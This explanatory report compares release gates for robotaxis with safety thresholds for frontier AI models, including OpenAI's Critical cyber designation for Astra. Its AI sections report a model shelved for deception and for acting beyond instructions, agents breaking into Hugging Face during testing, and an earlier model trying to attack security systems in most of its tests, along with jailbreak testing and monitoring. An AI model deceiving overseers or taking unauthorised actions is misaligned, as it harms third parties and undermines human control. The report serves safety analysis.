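# Safety thresholds for releasing AI systems: how developers set them, test them and act when they are missed

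## What a deployment gate is

A deployment gate is a decision point in the release of an AI system, which the system may pass only if it meets stated conditions. Safety-critical AI is AI whose failure or misuse can injure people or cause harm on a large scale. Its developers usually release a system in steps, to more people or with less supervision each time, and before each step somebody has to decide whether the system is ready. Self-driving vehicles have the longest record of such gates. The practice is much newer for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

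Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, went through a typical series of steps. In spring 2025 the company let some employees in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area hail cars that ran on its driver-assistance software, with someone in the driver's seat (Molla, *You can now ride in Tesla's robotaxi*). Tesla had counted more than 1,500 trips and 15,000 miles at that point, according to Fox Business' *Tesla launches test run for FSD Supervised, an AI-powered ride hailing service*. In June 2025 it opened the service to influencers and a handful of selected customers. The employee now sat in the front passenger seat to intervene when needed, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. In December Tesla tested the cars with nobody inside. On 22 January 2026 customers began to ride without an employee on board, at first in only "a few"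 of the cars, according to a post by Tesla's head of AI (Claims Journal, 2026). InsideEVs reported that one rider's video appeared to show a second Tesla following behind.

The last step took months to reach the whole fleet. Shortly before the service's first anniversary, a Bloomberg reporter took ten rides in Austin and found an employee in the front seat on three of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk's self-driving hype hits real-world traffic*. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet seemed to be running without supervision.

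Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, follows a similar order when it enters a new place. People first drive the cars by hand, then the software drives with a trained operator on board, and the operator leaves only after the company has judged the cars ready (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). Most of Waymo's first 20 million miles on public roads had an operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Only 74,000 of those miles were driverless by September 2020.

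### Missing a date and missing a threshold

A milestone is a planned point of progress, usually with a target date, and need not include a safety condition. A forecast is a claim about when a milestone will be reached, or how likely it is to be reached by a given date. A safety threshold is the measured or judged level that determines whether a gate opens. A waiver is a recorded decision to pass a gate despite an unmet condition.

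People outside a company often hear only about release dates. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said repeatedly in 2025 that the company would offer unsupervised rides before the end of the year, and Tesla did so three weeks late. Whether Tesla met its deadline is, by itself, very weak evidence of how safe the cars were.

OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Astra is a case of the other kind, in which a missed threshold stopped the release. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release in late September because the model fell slightly short of the bar for safety.

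Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of the two has happened. In April 2026 Musk blamed the robotaxi service's slow growth on "convenience issues", saying the cars were so cautious that they got stuck. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told the Los Angeles Times that the same behaviour probably meant the technology was not ready. Outsiders can check which explanation is right if the developer publishes its threshold in advance and also publishes the results, but not if it gives only a target date.

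### Who is on board, and where the system may drive

Most gates for self-driving vehicles change either how humans supervise the car or the conditions in which it drives. A safety driver sits in the driver's seat and can take over at once. A safety monitor, who often sits in the passenger seat, can stop the car but may lack full controls. Tesla has used monitors in Austin and safety drivers in the Bay Area. While a safety driver is on board, the developer can count critical interventions, which are takeovers that probably prevented a collision or other serious event. The developer loses most of this evidence when the driver is removed.

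A remote operator works from outside the vehicle and advises it or, in some services, drives it over a data link. Tesla has staff who can do both. Waymo's remote team gives the software information and direction but does not drive, according to Webb and colleagues. Whether remote staff can drive affects what a company can fairly call driverless. The term ordinarily means that no one in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, but Waymo's stricter definition also rules out a remote human driver.

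SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the usual scale of driving automation. At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set conditions and must get itself out of trouble without relying on a person to respond. The level describes how human and machine divide the work, not how well the machine drives. One model of car can operate at either level. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* explains that Tesla's Cybercab carried passengers in Austin at Level 4 while test drivers supervised other Cybercabs at Level 2, and that the two uses are recorded separately in US crash data. A crash rate from one use is therefore weak evidence about the other.

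The set conditions, such as the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system may drive, make up its operating domain. When the robotaxi company Motional removed the human supervisors from its Las Vegas cars in December 2026, it limited driverless rides to the downtown district, designated pick-up points on the Strip and certain shopping and entertainment areas, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Passing a gate in one domain does not clear a system for another. Waymo already had driverless service elsewhere when it began testing in Denver, its only test city with regular snow and ice. It still started there with drivers on board and, after removing them, let only employees ride at first, as CBS News' *Waymo enters second phase of testing in Denver* reported.

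### The two directions of a threshold

For a self-driving system, the threshold is a minimum level of safety. No car is free of risk, so setting the threshold means deciding how much residual risk people should accept. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. *Risk Management Core* (2023) states that this risk must be below the acceptable level.

To make that testable, a developer first chooses something to compare the system with, often the crash rate of human drivers, known as the human benchmark. From that comparison it derives the highest risk it will accept, which it then turns into one or more pass-or-fail test targets. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out this procedure. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes an example. Waymo runs each candidate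 version of its software through simulated scenarios chosen for the operating domain. It scores every scenario for collisions and serious injuries, adds up the results and compares them with its acceptance criteria.

A developer may also gather its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses safety cases. It calls for specific goals and evidence that the system meets them, but lets the developer choose the engineering method.

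A capability threshold instead marks a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which a model needs stronger safeguards before further use or release. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a system can do, such as limits on who gets access, refusals of dangerous requests, security against theft, and monitoring of use. If the model's measured ability is below the threshold, the ordinary safeguards are enough. Reaching or crossing the threshold does not by itself forbid a release, but the developer must then show that its safeguards meet a higher minimum standard.

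The direction matters because it determines whether poor testing delays a release or allows it. If a self-driving company has run too few tests to show that its car is safe, its rule requires it to delay the release. But if an AI company's tests are too weak to bring out what its model can do, the measured ability comes out below the threshold, and the company releases the model with inadequate safeguards.

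Improving a driving system also brings it closer to meeting its threshold, whereas making a frontier model more capable brings it closer to the point where its developer must do more.

Frontier models can also face a minimum standard of behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and Ray adds that the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. A model must be honest enough and keep to its instructions well enough, much as a robotaxi must be safe enough. Limiting who may use a model would not make it more honest, so a model could have strong enough safeguards for its dangerous abilities and still fail on its conduct. Jain also said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as on release, which suggests that a model may need to pass a gate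 before staff use it as well as before customers do.

### Where staged gates come from

Staged gates are older than AI. NASA divides the life of a space project into phases, with a "key decision point" between one phase and the next. *A Look Under the Hood of NPR 7120.5D* (Blythe, 2013), a guide to the agency's project rules, says these points "serve as gates." After reviews, including one by an independent board, a named official called the Decision Authority decides whether the project may continue. According to NASA Goddard's *7120.5D*, the points followed criticism of the agency by outside reviewers and were meant to "force a conscious decision" by management. Without such a point, a project can continue into the next phase just because nobody has stopped it.

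The rules also set what a project must submit at the gate and who may grant exceptions. NASA (2024), in a directive that ran until December 2025, required projects to submit specified "gate products" at each key decision point and listed which offices could approve a waiver of each requirement. Blythe explains that specialists whose funding is independent of the project approve waivers of technical requirements, on the principle that "projects don't check their own work." A life-cycle chapter from NASA also allows a project to proceed on condition that it resolves certain problems by an agreed time, and a project that fails may get the chance to redo its design.

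Many manufacturers hold similar phase reviews when they develop a product. Clinical trials are perhaps a closer parallel to a robotaxi launch, because they also expose more people to the risk as evidence accumulates. A new drug typically goes first to a small group, to check safety and dose, then to more patients and then into large comparative trials, before a regulator decides whether it can be sold. But a drug's formula stays the same after approval, whereas AI developers keep changing their software, so a new version may have to pass the same gate again.

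### Who sets the gate

Developers set some gates themselves. OpenAI applied its own standard to GPT-6.1 Astra and made the decision itself. Tesla has faced few rules in Texas, so it largely chose the timing of its steps in Austin.

A regulator may instead require a permit, as California does. The robotaxi project of Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro has had to pass both kinds of gate. The partners began testing with a driver in December 2025 and obtained the state's driverless testing permit the following May, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. They did not announce the start of driverless tests until November 2026, about six months after getting the permit. Employee rides are to follow, and a public launch is planned for early 2027. Permission to test does not include unrestricted permission to carry paying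 passengers, as Miles (2026) points out in *Uber Robotaxis Are Now Driving Without Humans*.

In California, Tesla's cars appear in the same app as its Texas robotaxis, but humans drive or supervise them. A company lawyer told the state's utilities commission that the software in use there was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver." State officials told the Los Angeles Times that, by mid-2026, Tesla had not taken the steps needed to offer a driverless service.

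Regulators can also set the threshold itself. The UN's Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). Only the EU text ties its acceptance criteria to the system's operating domain, so the UN text leaves more room for argument about which human drivers, on which roads, a system has to match.

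## Setting the safety threshold for a self-driving system

Developers and regulators often say that a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human driver. Before anyone can test that, the developer has to choose which harms to count, whether to measure them per mile or another way, which human drivers to compare the car with, and how much better than those drivers it must be. Some of these choices can change the result severalfold. A developer that chooses after seeing its own crash data could make a mediocre car look safe.

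### Which harms to count

The usual goal is a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting major injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage.

Deaths are too rare to guide a first release, which is one reason to count more than deaths. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles and point out that robotaxi companies were then claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. A developer therefore has to rely partly on lesser crashes, which are far more common, and assume that a system with few of them will also cause few deaths. That assumption can fail, because a faulty software update could cause a cluster of fatal crashes in a fleet that had previously had almost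 no crashes, even minor ones.

Counting several kinds of harm requires a scale of severity. Waymo draws on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), according to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). Researchers have used records of real crashes to estimate how likely each level of injury is, given the change in the vehicle's speed, the type of collision, and the person's age and seat belt use. With those estimates, a developer can grade a simulated crash by the injuries it would probably have caused. Waymo does not count years of life lost, disability or pain, although its framework leaves room to add them.

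The developer must also decide how much weight to give each level. Waymo gives the most weight to the most severe events, including those that would injure people outside a car, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb et al., 2020).

Koopman and Widen propose that a self-driving system should beat human drivers both on crashes for which it was at fault and on all crashes together. They object to leaving out crashes that were mainly someone else's fault, giving the example of a robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers. The law would blame the following driver every time, yet the robotaxis' sudden braking might be the cause.

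### Miles, trips and encounters

Most developers measure crashes per mile driven. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity. Rates per mile can be misleading for other kinds of failure. A car that rarely comes to a stop sign will run very few of them per mile, even if it runs half of those it encounters. Waymo sets its targets for traffic rules either as events per mile or as a success rate per encounter.

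A rate per trip would measure more directly the risk a passenger takes on each ride. But longer trips carry more risk, so two services with equally safe cars could have different rates if one ran longer trips. Waymo does track trips that its cars fail to complete, but as a separate measure from crashes.

None of these rates limits the total harm. If a fleet doubles its mileage at a constant crash rate, it has twice as many crashes. Waymo therefore also caps the fleet's mileage when it approves a release.

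### Which human drivers

Waymo considered two benchmarks and found both too low. The first was the driving test for a new licence, which covers basic skills in normal traffic but not emergencies. The second was a driver who is drunk, speeding, distracted or drowsy. Such drivers cause most fatal crashes, but almost any system would meet this benchmark because software does not get drunk or tired. Webb and colleagues instead chose what they call a nominal safe driver.

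By 2025 Waymo was using different benchmarks for different questions. It judged how well its software reacts when another road user does something dangerous by comparing the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. This comparison is demanding because real drivers are often looking elsewhere. Waymo judged the predicted collision rate against a benchmark derived from human driving and adjusted to make the comparison fair.

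Comparisons with human drivers need to be adjusted for differences in vehicles and driving conditions, because a system that drove no better than a human could look several times safer just by keeping to safer roads. Koopman and Widen imagine a developer comparing a new self-driving car on empty city streets in fair weather with the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow, at twilight or on dangerous secondary roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

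To correct for this, a developer needs crash rates for human drivers in the same conditions. US crash data are plentiful, but Webb and colleagues found them hard to break down by the conditions of a particular operating domain. Data sets also record severity in different ways and contain few of the worst crashes. Whether to include drunk drivers in the benchmark is partly a policy choice, because there is no purely statistical reason to include them or leave them out. Leaving them out makes the benchmark stricter.

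Equipment can distort the comparison even when roads and drivers match. Suppose that every self-driving car has automatic emergency braking and most human-driven cars do not. The self-driving fleet might have 10 per cent fewer deaths only because of the brakes, even though its software drives slightly worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of one automation feature had an 11 per cent higher crash rate with the feature on than with it off. When equipment differs, the fair comparison is with the same car driven by a human.

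### Unreasonable risk and positive risk balance

Once it has a benchmark, a developer can aim for a positive risk balance, which means that its system causes less harm overall than human drivers would. In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing automated systems was not justifiable without a positive risk balance. The German car industry in particular has relied on this idea since then.

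The legal and engineering standard in the United States is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO, the international standards body, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition contains no number and does not mention human drivers. To make this standard testable, a developer sets acceptance criteria for the different sources of risk and gives each criterion a measurable value to meet, called a validation target. *Risk Management Core* notes that a positive risk balance can serve as one such criterion.

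The industry has not always distinguished a positive risk balance from the absence of unreasonable risk. A white paper from carmakers and suppliers, published by BMW Group, aims to demonstrate the first but defines safety as the second. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the link between the two needs clarifying.

A system can have a positive risk balance and still pose an unreasonable risk. In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, self-driving cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Few people would accept these cars, despite the overall reduction in deaths. Tesla has had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs, which suggests that regulators will treat a specific behaviour as unacceptable whatever the overall safety record.

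The opposite result is also possible. Suppose a cautious robotaxi is bumped from behind at low speed more often than human drivers are, but has serious crashes exactly as often as they do. It would then do more harm overall than human driving, so it would not have a positive risk balance. But the public might well accept some extra minor damage for the sake of people who cannot drive.

Regulations do not settle which test should take priority. The EU's rules give accident statistics as an example of an acceptance criterion. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, it remains unclear how a developer could deal in practice with anything beyond those statistics. The UK's main criterion is that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a developer whose system is already safer than human drivers would still have to remove a danger if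 it could do so at reasonable cost.

### How high to set the bar

Proposals for how much safer self-driving cars should be than human drivers range from about 10 per cent to a hundredfold. The low figure comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled how many lives could be saved by releasing cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect. The high figure comes from a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

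The case for early release is that even a slightly safer car would save many lives if it were widely used. At one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause 13 or 14 deaths in a billion miles, and a car that was 10 per cent safer would prevent one or two of them. Tens of thousands of people die on US roads every year, so the same improvement across all driving would save thousands. On this view, each year spent waiting for a better car means thousands of avoidable deaths.

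Koopman and Widen agree that a positive risk balance is necessary but argue that it is not enough. First, an average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. They quote Goodall's example of a self-driving car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which the public may reject despite the net saving of 900 lives. Second, they argue that a good overall record does not excuse a developer for leaving in place a fault that a design change could fix at reasonable cost, such as one that causes repeated crashes at emergency scenes.

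A supporter of early release can answer that the 1,000 occupants have as strong a claim to protection as the 100 pedestrians. Software can also improve after release, and delaying release until the developer has fixed every known fault may cause more deaths than the faults would.

Koopman and Widen reply to the first point on both moral and legal grounds. The pedestrians bear a new risk from a technology they may never use, and a European Commission report on automated vehicles recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before. Courts also judge the particular crash, not the driver's lifetime average, so a person who has saved 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Koopman and Widen think a computer driver should face the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible. They also warn that the industry would lose public trust by ignoring this.

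If a developer releases the car and improves it later, present road users take a risk for the sake of future ones, who may not benefit. The developer can sometimes avoid this dilemma by keeping the car out of situations it handles badly, which limits where and when the car can drive but does not delay the whole release.

Much of the dispute is about what the developer knows when it decides. Kalra and Groves's argument is strong if a car really is 10 per cent safer. But no developer can measure a 10 per cent difference in deaths before a first release, because that would take many billions of miles, so it has to rely on a prediction. Predictions can be badly wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after the programme had driven far fewer miles than human drivers average per death. A bad software update, or a power cut that disables traffic lights, can also cause hundreds of self-driving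 cars to fail at once, whereas most forecasts assume that failures happen independently.

This makes a 10 per cent margin a poor threshold for a first release, even for someone who accepts the RAND argument in full. An error in the benchmark could easily be larger than the margin. If a developer demanded a tenfold improvement instead, small errors in the benchmark would hardly matter, but the developer might hold back a car that could already save lives. As a fleet's mileage grows, the uncertainty shrinks and the case for a smaller margin gets stronger, though the objections about pedestrians and avoidable faults remain.

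### Waymo's acceptance criteria

Waymo's published method is meant to address both average performance and individual failures. In the 2020 version, the company set separate performance criteria for each operating domain and focused most on severe events. It assessed how well the driving software avoided crashes, completed trips and followed the rules of the road. To predict crashes, Waymo replayed logs of its own driving in simulation, including simulating what would have happened if a human operator had not taken over. It then compared the predicted collisions at each level of severity with its human benchmark. Webb and colleagues describe the final step as an overall judgement by engineers and safety specialists. If the car was not ready, Waymo delayed the change while it dealt with the critical problems.

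The 2023 paper on the safety case explains how Waymo checks that its criteria leave nothing important out. It divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into a car.

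For driving behaviour, Favarò and colleagues then ask five things about each criterion:

- how severe the possible harm is
- whether the self-driving car started the conflict or responded to one
- whether the criterion concerns obeying rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the system is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion can judge a single event or only a rate

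The answers show where a criterion has gaps. For example, Waymo's collision avoidance test covers only conflicts that other road users start, so another criterion has to cover conflicts that the software starts itself. The last item on the list matters for the dispute over averages. Waymo uses both collision rates and reviews of single events. A collision rate can look good while the car handles one type of junction dangerously, and a review of single events can miss a small rise in the rate.

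The 2025 paper lists twelve acceptance criteria, which also form the branches of Waymo's safety case.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design shortfalls and foreseeable misuse | Completed analyses, and measures against each cause that exceeds its risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how bad the result would be | Detailed analysis of every substantial risk, then a fix or escalation |
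| Verification and validation | Requirements for the vehicle, its driving and the service | A passed test for each requirement, or an assessment of the risk left by a failed one |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users start | A minimum score in each group of scenarios, relative to the model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity level | A comparison with the human benchmark and with earlier releases |
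| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Rates that meet set targets, for example near high-speed roads |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Minimum scores in scenarios and target rates for priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | A qualitative judgement against targets that depend on the context |
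| High-severity assessment | Foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury | Good coverage, few newly discovered situations and proficient driving in the known ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs from road driving and simulation | A resolution for every relevant bug, graded by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Review, approval and a deadline for any risk that stays above "very low" |
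| Field safety | Cars already in service | Prompt action on new risks, up to suspending the service |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, and others measure whether staff have done the safety work thoroughly. The specialist responsible for each method reports how the release did against that method's target, and senior staff weigh the reports together. Waymo does not combine the results into one score, because nobody has found a way to put such different risks on a single numerical scale.

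No criterion automatically outranks the others, and one missed target seldom decides whether a release is approved. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event can still block a release, and that this has happened. New criteria usually start as background information and count formally only after Waymo has tried them out. The people who approve a release also decide how widely and how fast to introduce it, so they can respond to a weak result by narrowing the operating domain or cutting the mileage.

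The separate criterion for vulnerable road users shows how the criteria are meant to work together. It collects notable events from all the other assessments, so a release with a low overall collision rate could still do badly on this criterion because of how it behaves around cyclists. This partly answers the objection about shifted risk, and the criterion for traffic rules partly answers the one about negligent driving.

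*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a stricter scheme. The evaluator first applies fixed rules about how the car must behave, and only systems that break none of them go on to an assessment of likelihood and severity. A developer therefore cannot offset a clear violation with good results elsewhere, but a car could fail over a minor breach if the rules are badly written. Waymo's approach allows more judgement, which also makes it easier for a developer to rationalise a release.

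Waymo limits that danger by setting or reconfirming the targets before each evaluation begins. The published criteria let outsiders check whether Waymo has considered a type of harm, but not how much of it the company will accept, because the 2025 paper gives no numbers for the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators need to agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

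### Tesla's mileage target and crash comparisons

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving, after earlier suggesting that 6 billion would be enough. This threshold is an amount of data and does not measure how safely the system drives. The miles come from customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software. The fleet passed 10 billion later in the year, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

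The 10 billion miles are a milestone for data collection. More driving exposes the software to more rare situations, and Tesla can use the recordings to train it, but the total rises at the same speed whether the cars crash often or never. Between January and late April, the fleet's daily mileage rose from 14 million to roughly 29 million. That cut the time needed to drive another billion miles from 71 days to about 34, so Tesla could reach its target twice as fast even if the driving did not improve. The target also did not determine when Tesla would release the system, since Musk postponed unsupervised driving in customers' own cars until the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

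Tesla's crash statistics at least measure harm. Its safety page reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the software on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, which would make the supervised cars about eight times safer. Musk has treated such figures as a basis for decisions. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics over the next month or two and then let drivers text at the wheel. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed drivers to text.

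For much of 2025, Tesla's executives said that a car using the software was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but had compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a tow truck removed a vehicle (carried by Carrier Management, May 2026, and Telegraph India). Many crashes that need a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag, so the human figure included many milder crashes that Tesla had left out of its own.

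This mismatch inflated the claimed level of safety by a factor of three. If the whole factor applies to the ten-times claim, the corrected figure is a little over three times. Tesla could easily have avoided the error, because the federal data it used also include crashes with airbag deployments.

Vehicle age distorted the comparison further. Tesla compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many recent safety features. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman told Reuters. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for the investigation called the result misleading marketing.

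Even a fair comparison would not show that the cars can drive alone, because a person was supervising them. Former Tesla employees described video clips in which the software failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. Reuters did not see the clips. If the accounts are accurate, such a drive would count as crash-free in Tesla's figures, even though someone might have died if the driver had not taken over.

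Tesla's robotaxis in Austin have a much worse record. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by February 2026, a rate that Electrek puts at about four times that of human drivers in similar urban conditions. Fortune (2026) gives the same factor, based on Tesla's own published findings. The factor of four may exaggerate the difference, because two of the crashes involved reversing into fixed objects at 1 and 2 miles per hour, which few human drivers would report. But another car hit a fixed object at 17 miles per hour while driving straight ahead.

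Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. It had revised its method before the investigation appeared, and in November 2025 Musk showed shareholders a chart with the slightly more modest claim of 85 per cent fewer crashes. The federal road safety agency referred questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

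## Setting the safety threshold for a frontier AI model

Developers of frontier AI models set safety thresholds by starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ability that would allow it. They have no benchmark like the crash rate of human drivers, which developers of self-driving cars can use, because the disasters they most want to prevent are extremely rare or have never happened. Each company publishes its thresholds in a safety framework, a policy on what it will do when a model reaches certain levels of ability.

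### From a path to harm to a required safeguard

The developer usually identifies a way a model could lead to severe harm, describes the ability that would make this possible, chooses tests that would reveal that ability, and decides which safeguards a model with it must have.

In cybersecurity, for example, a criminal group might use a model to break into many hospitals and power companies. Such groups already exist, so the developer has to ask what holds them back now. If they lack people who can find and exploit unknown software flaws, the dangerous ability is doing that work without an expert. A suitable test gives the model real, well-defended software and checks whether it can produce a working attack. A written exam on computer security would be much worse, since a model could pass it and still be unable to break into anything. The expected route of attack also determines the safeguards.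 Refusals and access limits make it harder for criminals to use the model through the company's service, and strong security makes it harder for them to steal it.

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other dangers, including long-range autonomy, self-replication and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), in a separate group for research until they meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI handles persuasion through other policies. The choice of areas matters because safeguards tied to a threshold apply only to dangers that have one.

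### OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity

OpenAI sets two levels for each area it tracks. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones.

In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits the scale of attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

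The Critical level also has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The first is that the model can, without human help, produce working zero-day exploits of every severity level against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owner has specially protected. The second condition is that the model can invent a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

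Critical differs from High mainly in how well defended the targets are and how little help the model needs. A model that automates attacks on moderately defended company networks could be High but not Critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks before the company releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

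An incident in July 2026 showed why the earlier deadline makes sense. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No customer was involved, so limits on customer access could not have prevented the break-in.

### The designation of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this view the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights, the numbers a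 thief would need to copy it. It also began to monitor Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and testing.

OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, which came from automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments.

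Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra managed to run its own code on the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text to do it. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.

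The experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results fit the zero-day condition better than either benchmark alone would. A perfect score on known flaws is weak evidence of a model's ability to find new ones. But the condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published account of the expert assessments describes two. OpenAI also explains the finding in slightly softer terms than the condition, saying that the model can work "without a person guiding each step" if it has the right tools and access. No score settled whether the model met the condition, so the company had to judge that success against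 two difficult targets was good evidence of success against many others. That seems reasonable, especially as browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software.

Once Astra was rated Critical, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards covered both misuse by malicious people and harmful actions that the model took without authorisation. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably and added classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. In a set of tests that used jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the model's own refusals, not what the classifiers might also have stopped. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers risky.

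To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions after release, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

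OpenAI concluded that these measures sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber abilities. *Path to Astra* does not specify what refusal rate would have been too low, so readers can see that Astra did much better than its predecessor but not how close it came to failing.

### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

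OpenAI's August announcement was a precautionary designation, in which a developer applies some or all of the safeguards for a threshold before establishing that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having determined that the model needed them.

When a model fails to carry out an attack in testing, it may still be capable of one, because the testers may have used poor instructions or given it too little time. A successful attack does prove the ability. Showing that a model is below a threshold therefore takes longer than showing that it has crossed one, and in the meantime the developer has to treat the model as either safe or dangerous.

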